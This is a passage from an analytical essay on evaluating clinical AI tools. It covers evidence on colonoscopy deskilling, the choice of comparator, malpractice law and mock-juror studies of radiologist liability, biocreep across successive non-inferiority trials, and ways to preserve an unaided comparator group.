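The Dutch hospital can compare its blood-culture tool with doctors who have never used it, because the patient records are older than the tool. A hospital that attempts the same comparison five years after installing a tool may have no such doctors left. Its doctors' unaided skill may have changed, and courts may expect them to use the tool. Researchers testing the next product will probably compare it with the installed tool, because that tool has become usual care.

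### Whether clinicians lose skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Commercial AI software marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers belonged to a larger trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare how the same 19 doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

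| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was running.

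Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. The fall was also steepest at the two centers with the highest rates beforehand, which could be regression to the mean, where unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per examination as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of them.

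The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study with direct evidence of lost skill. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

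| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed.

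The trial can't rule out a lasting loss. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations almost a year and a half after their first, on average, and learning in that time could have hidden a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

A third study suggests that unaided skill can improve after AI is adopted. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one center, where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without it didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, while the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring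 but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software.

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent, which seems fair. The case that AI erodes skill rests on one study, whose result has a serious alternative explanation. But no study has been designed to show that any loss is smaller than an acceptable margin.

### Clinicians as they were, or as they have become

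If the Polish figures are right, the same software can look helpful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 253 of every 1,000 patients. On days without AI, the same doctors would have found them in 224, so the AI seems to help 29 patients. Before they had ever used AI, they would have found them in 284, so by that comparison 31 patients are worse off. Chance could explain either difference, but if these rates held in a much larger study, the two comparisons would still point in opposite directions.

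Budzyń and colleagues think this could have affected earlier randomized trials. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and not for others, the patients without AI may get worse care than they would have outside the trial, in which case they don't represent usual care well. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. She points out that nobody can tell how much of this gap comes from lost skill without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had also used AI.

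A study of US veterans' hospitals largely avoids the problem because its two groups of doctors worked in different places. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected hospitals that had received the software and 547 doctors at 97 control hospitals. Detection was significantly higher with AI at every skill level. This is good evidence that lost skill in the comparison group doesn't explain the whole benefit.

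The right comparator depends on what the hospital is deciding. A hospital that has never used AI should compare it with how its doctors perform now, before any exposure. If the AI will weaken their unaided skill, that loss counts as an effect of adopting it. A hospital that already uses AI and is considering switching it off should compare it with how its doctors would perform afterward. On the Polish figures, they would start at 224 per 1,000, but if the Norwegian researchers are right, they might return to 284 within months.

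If an assessor always compared a tool with how clinicians perform unaided after adopting it, the tool would look better if it had weakened their skills. A tool that found adenomas in 253 patients would look better the further the unaided detection rate fell, though patients would be no better off. This resembles the case of the managers who dismissed their night radiologists and then compared the AI with having no one to read the scans.

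Doctors' loss of skill matters most where the AI is used for only some patients. Suppose doctors using an AI tool find adenomas in 33 of every 100 patients, but their unaided rate falls from 28 to 22. A hospital that uses the tool for everyone finds adenomas in five more patients per 100 than before. If it has only enough machines for half of its patients, the overall rate is 27.5, slightly lower than before it adopted the tool. The hospital has to use the tool in at least about 55% of examinations to exceed its original rate.

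Adopting AI can also improve the comparator. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues suggest that doctors at their center may have learned from the AI and applied those lessons in the rooms without it. If exposure raises the unaided rate from 28 to 31 and the AI group reaches 33, comparing the rooms shows a gain of two, even though the AI produced a gain of five.

### When courts expect doctors to use AI

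The law can change the comparator even if clinicians' skills stay the same. In a 2019 article in the *Arizona Law Review*, Froomkin and colleagues argued that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some fields (quoted in Berz). A competent clinician would then be one who uses AI. A court that would once have excused a radiologist for missing a tumor could find a breach of duty, because a competent radiologist would have had the software's warning.

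The argument relies on older American cases in which courts found a customary practice negligent. The most famous is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios. The judge held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what is required.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied similar reasoning to medicine. Barbara Helling's eye doctors had treated her for years before they measured her eye pressure at age 32. By then she had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 people of that age has the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and the damage to her sight was permanent.

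Few other courts followed *Helling*, and AI is harder to adopt and riskier to use than a pressure test. The pressure test took moments and needed only a simple instrument, whereas Berz notes that Britain's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for deploying an AI tool, 20 of them legally necessary. Using AI can also lead to biopsies for healthy people. But if an AI tool became as cheap and safe as the pressure test, a court that agreed with *Helling* would have little reason to excuse doctors who ignored it.

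Froomkin and colleagues worried that the duty they predicted could push doctors out of diagnosis altogether, leaving nobody able to check the machine, and they wanted the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved. That worry becomes more serious if doctors' unaided skill does fade.

### Why better on average may not be enough

Berz replies that under English law, accuracy alone can't create a duty to use AI. She sets three conditions. Regulators must have approved the tool, since a doctor can't be negligent for refusing to use something unlawful. An authoritative body must have endorsed it, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on what works and is worth its cost. And the tool must be transparent enough for doctors to judge it. Before they use it, they need to know what it is for, what data its developers trained it on and where it performs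 badly. When it gives a result, they need some explanation that makes clinical sense, such as which features of a growth led it to flag possible cancer.

If all three conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool has to explain why. Berz would accept that the tool was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that the case was unlike those the tool was designed for. She would also accept evidence that the tool is biased against patients like the one being treated, but not mere unease about AI. Berz thus keeps the duty that Froomkin and colleagues predicted, but makes it depend on institutions as well as accuracy, so it would arise later and at an identifiable time.

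She also argues that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. In the earlier example of ten doctors, the AI did better than the average, but if Doctor A had to defer to it, her patients would get ten fewer correct diagnoses.

This is a strong argument against making Doctor A defer, but it doesn't help the patients of Doctor J, the weakest of the ten. It is also in tension with the principle, which Berz explains, that courts hold all doctors to one standard whatever their ability. If a doctor can't defend herself by proving that she is worse than most, it isn't obvious that her own accuracy should decide whether she has to consult an AI. A duty to consult the AI is also much weaker than a duty to obey it. Doctor A could read its answer, disagree, and record her reasons.

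The demand for an explanation is also open to dispute, since doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Berz answers that drugs have passed trials with clear standards of safety and efficacy, and that current approval of AI offers no comparable assurance. That difference is a reason to demand better trials. If a tool had passed them but went unused because nobody could explain its results, a patient whose tumor it would have found might reasonably ask why the explanation mattered.

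In the United States, the timing may depend more on how many doctors use AI. In Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026), the law professor David Simon says not using AI won't be a breach until enough doctors use it, and that the change will come gradually, in some subspecialties before others. Such a test would let the profession set its own pace, which the court in *The T.J. Hooper* refused to allow. A hospital in a poor district might also be able to go without AI for longer and still meet the standard of care, because American courts consider a provider's circumstances.

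### Blame for disagreeing with AI

Jurors may start comparing clinicians with AI before the law changes. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented hypothetical lawsuits to 1,334 American adults (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers varied the AI's findings on the same scan.

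*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both figures were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. Participants were also less likely to side with the patient if they learned how often the AI made mistakes. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all.

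The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and the patient suffered the same injury. Participants seem to have compared her with a radiologist who had received a warning, rather than one working alone. That is somewhat reasonable, because a competent doctor who gets a warning should look again. But how much the warning should count depends on how many false warnings she gets.

Berz's mammogram example shows how large the difference can be. Of 1,000 women without symptoms, ten have cancer. An AI that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women would flag nine women with cancer and 89 without it. A radiologist who disagreed with every flag would be right 89 times out of 98. Yet only the nine women with cancer could sue her for missing it, so jurors would only hear cases in which the AI was right. Knowing the AI's error rate helps jurors take into account the 89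 flags she was right to reject.

A follow-up study tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how people judge her. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants thought she was at fault when she had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that the first reading was without AI and the second with it. Reading every scan twice would protect radiologists, but it would use up time the software was supposed to save.

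These percentages don't predict real verdicts, because the participants answered questions about a hypothetical case without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. Radiologists may still react to the risk of being sued. Bernstein worries that they will order needless scans to protect themselves. They might also stop disagreeing with the software, which would change what "a clinician with AI" means. In the MASAI trial, radiologists often overruled the software. If fear of lawsuits led radiologists elsewhere to recall nearly every woman the software rated as highest-risk, they might not match the trial's low rate of false alarms.

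In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by its errors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief from earlier that month that similarly divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organizations.

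Shielding doctors is fair to patients only if somebody else has to compensate them for harm. In an Alabama case about a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. If a shield had also protected the doctors, the patient's family might have had nobody to sue. The proposal also seems aimed mainly at doctors whom an AI has misled. It may not help a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right, which is the situation mock jurors judged most harshly.

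### How small losses add up

Once a screening program has replaced its second radiologist with AI, the next trial will probably compare a new tool with that AI, because few programs would bring back the radiologist just for a trial. If each new tool can be up to 20% worse than the last, the losses can compound. The table starts with the 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women in MASAI's comparison group and assumes that three tools in a row are each worse by almost the full 20%.

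| Screening method | Interval cancers per 100,000 women | Increase over two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 176 | |
| First tool | 211 | 20% |
| Second tool | 253 | 44% |
| Third tool | 304 | 73% |

The third figure comes from 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728. All three trials would have reported non-inferiority, yet 128 more women per 100,000 would have an interval cancer than under the original system. The number of extra cancers allowed per 100,000 also grows with each trial, from 35 to 42 to 51, because the 20% margin is calculated from a higher rate each time. If the program instead set the margin at 35 extra cancers per 100,000 each time, the rate with the third tool would reach 281, an increase of 60% over the original system.

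Statisticians call this problem biocreep. The worst case is unlikely to happen by accident, since a tool that is 20% worse will nearly always fail its trial, but a tool that is only slightly worse is more likely to pass. Suppose three tools are each 5% worse than the method before them, and each trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of success when the methods are equal. Each tool then has about a 54% chance of passing, and there is about a 15% chance that all three will. Screening with the third tool would result in 16% more interval cancers than screening with two radiologists. If many companies run trials and programs adopt whatever passes, some sequences like this are likely.

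Gains multiply in the same way. If each of three successive tools prevented 12% of the interval cancers that occurred with the method before it, which is MASAI's best estimate for AI-supported reading, the third would result in 32% fewer interval cancers than reading by two radiologists. New software is often better than old, so screening programs may usually improve as they update their tools. But a program that has kept only its latest tool as a comparator can't tell whether its results have improved or worsened overall.

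Multiplying the published results together also compounds their uncertainty. Three trials that each report a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.15, would each meet a 20% margin. Their combined ratio is still 1.00, but the interval widens to about 0.79 to 1.27, so together they can't rule out that the last tool is more than 20% worse than the original care.

Loss of skill by radiologists could make the problem worse. If their unaided performance declined after the first tool arrived, even a program that brought back two radiologists for a trial would be comparing the new tool with a weaker version of the original comparator.

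### Ways to keep a comparator

The most reliable remedy is to keep a group of clinicians who don't use the AI, as the veterans' hospitals did. They have to be different clinicians from those who use it, because doctors who work without the software only on certain days are still exposed to it on the others. While a health system is still installing a tool, this withholds little from patients, since some hospitals have to wait anyway. After that, patients in the AI-free group may be getting worse care for the sake of the comparison.

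The drawbacks and value of such a group depend on how common the outcome is. If a screening program of 100,000 women kept 5,000 of them on the old system, and AI is as good as MASAI's best estimate, the group would have about one extra interval cancer and need about 4,600 extra readings. But it would have only about nine interval cancers in total, and chance could easily make that four or 15, so the program would learn almost nothing about whether its AI was getting worse. Adenomas are far more common, so about 820 colonoscopies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one.

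A cheaper option is for clinicians who normally use AI to work without it at regular intervals, which might also help them keep their skill. In the final phase of Pedersen and colleagues' study, clinicians worked without AI for a long period. If the AI is better, patients seen during these periods get worse care. The results also measure doctors whose skills may have changed through using AI. A hospital could avoid the risk to patients by testing its doctors on old scans, though doctors may try harder on a test than at work.

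Radiologists could also record an opinion on each scan before they see the AI's. The hospital would then have an unaided reading for every patient. Mock jurors also judge doctors who work this way more favorably. But this takes extra time, and the first reading may not be the radiologist's best. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected help from AI.

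Silent running, or shadow deployment, hides the AI's output from the people treating the patients. Before a launch, it allows a comparison with clinicians who have never used the AI. Later, a hospital can run a new version silently alongside the current one and compare the two on the same patients. Silent running can't show how clinicians would respond to the output or whether patients would do better. It also carries a legal risk. If the AI flags a brain bleed that the radiologist misses, the hospital has a record of a warning that nobody read, and a jury might hold that against it. The hospital could have somebody check the most urgent flags, but the AI's output could then affect some patients' care.

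The last option is a fixed historical reference. A program could require every new tool to stay within 20% of the original two radiologists, so that no tool could exceed 211 interval cancers per 100,000 women, however many tools had come before it. If the first tool were 10% worse than the radiologists, the second could be only about 9% worse than the first. In principle, this stops losses from building up, but patients, scanners and treatments change. The Polish centers' patients may have changed within months, when the screening program closed. After ten years, a rise in interval cancers could have little to do with the software.

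Storing old scans solves part of this problem. If a program keeps several thousand scans from before it adopted AI, along with the radiologists' original readings and what later happened to each woman, it can test every new tool on the same cases. The program has to keep these scans from developers, who might otherwise train their software on them, and add newer scans as equipment changes. Ordinary record-keeping rules won't be enough. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an interval cancer can take longer than that to appear. A program that didn't save its radiologists' unaided readings before adopting AI can't collect them later.
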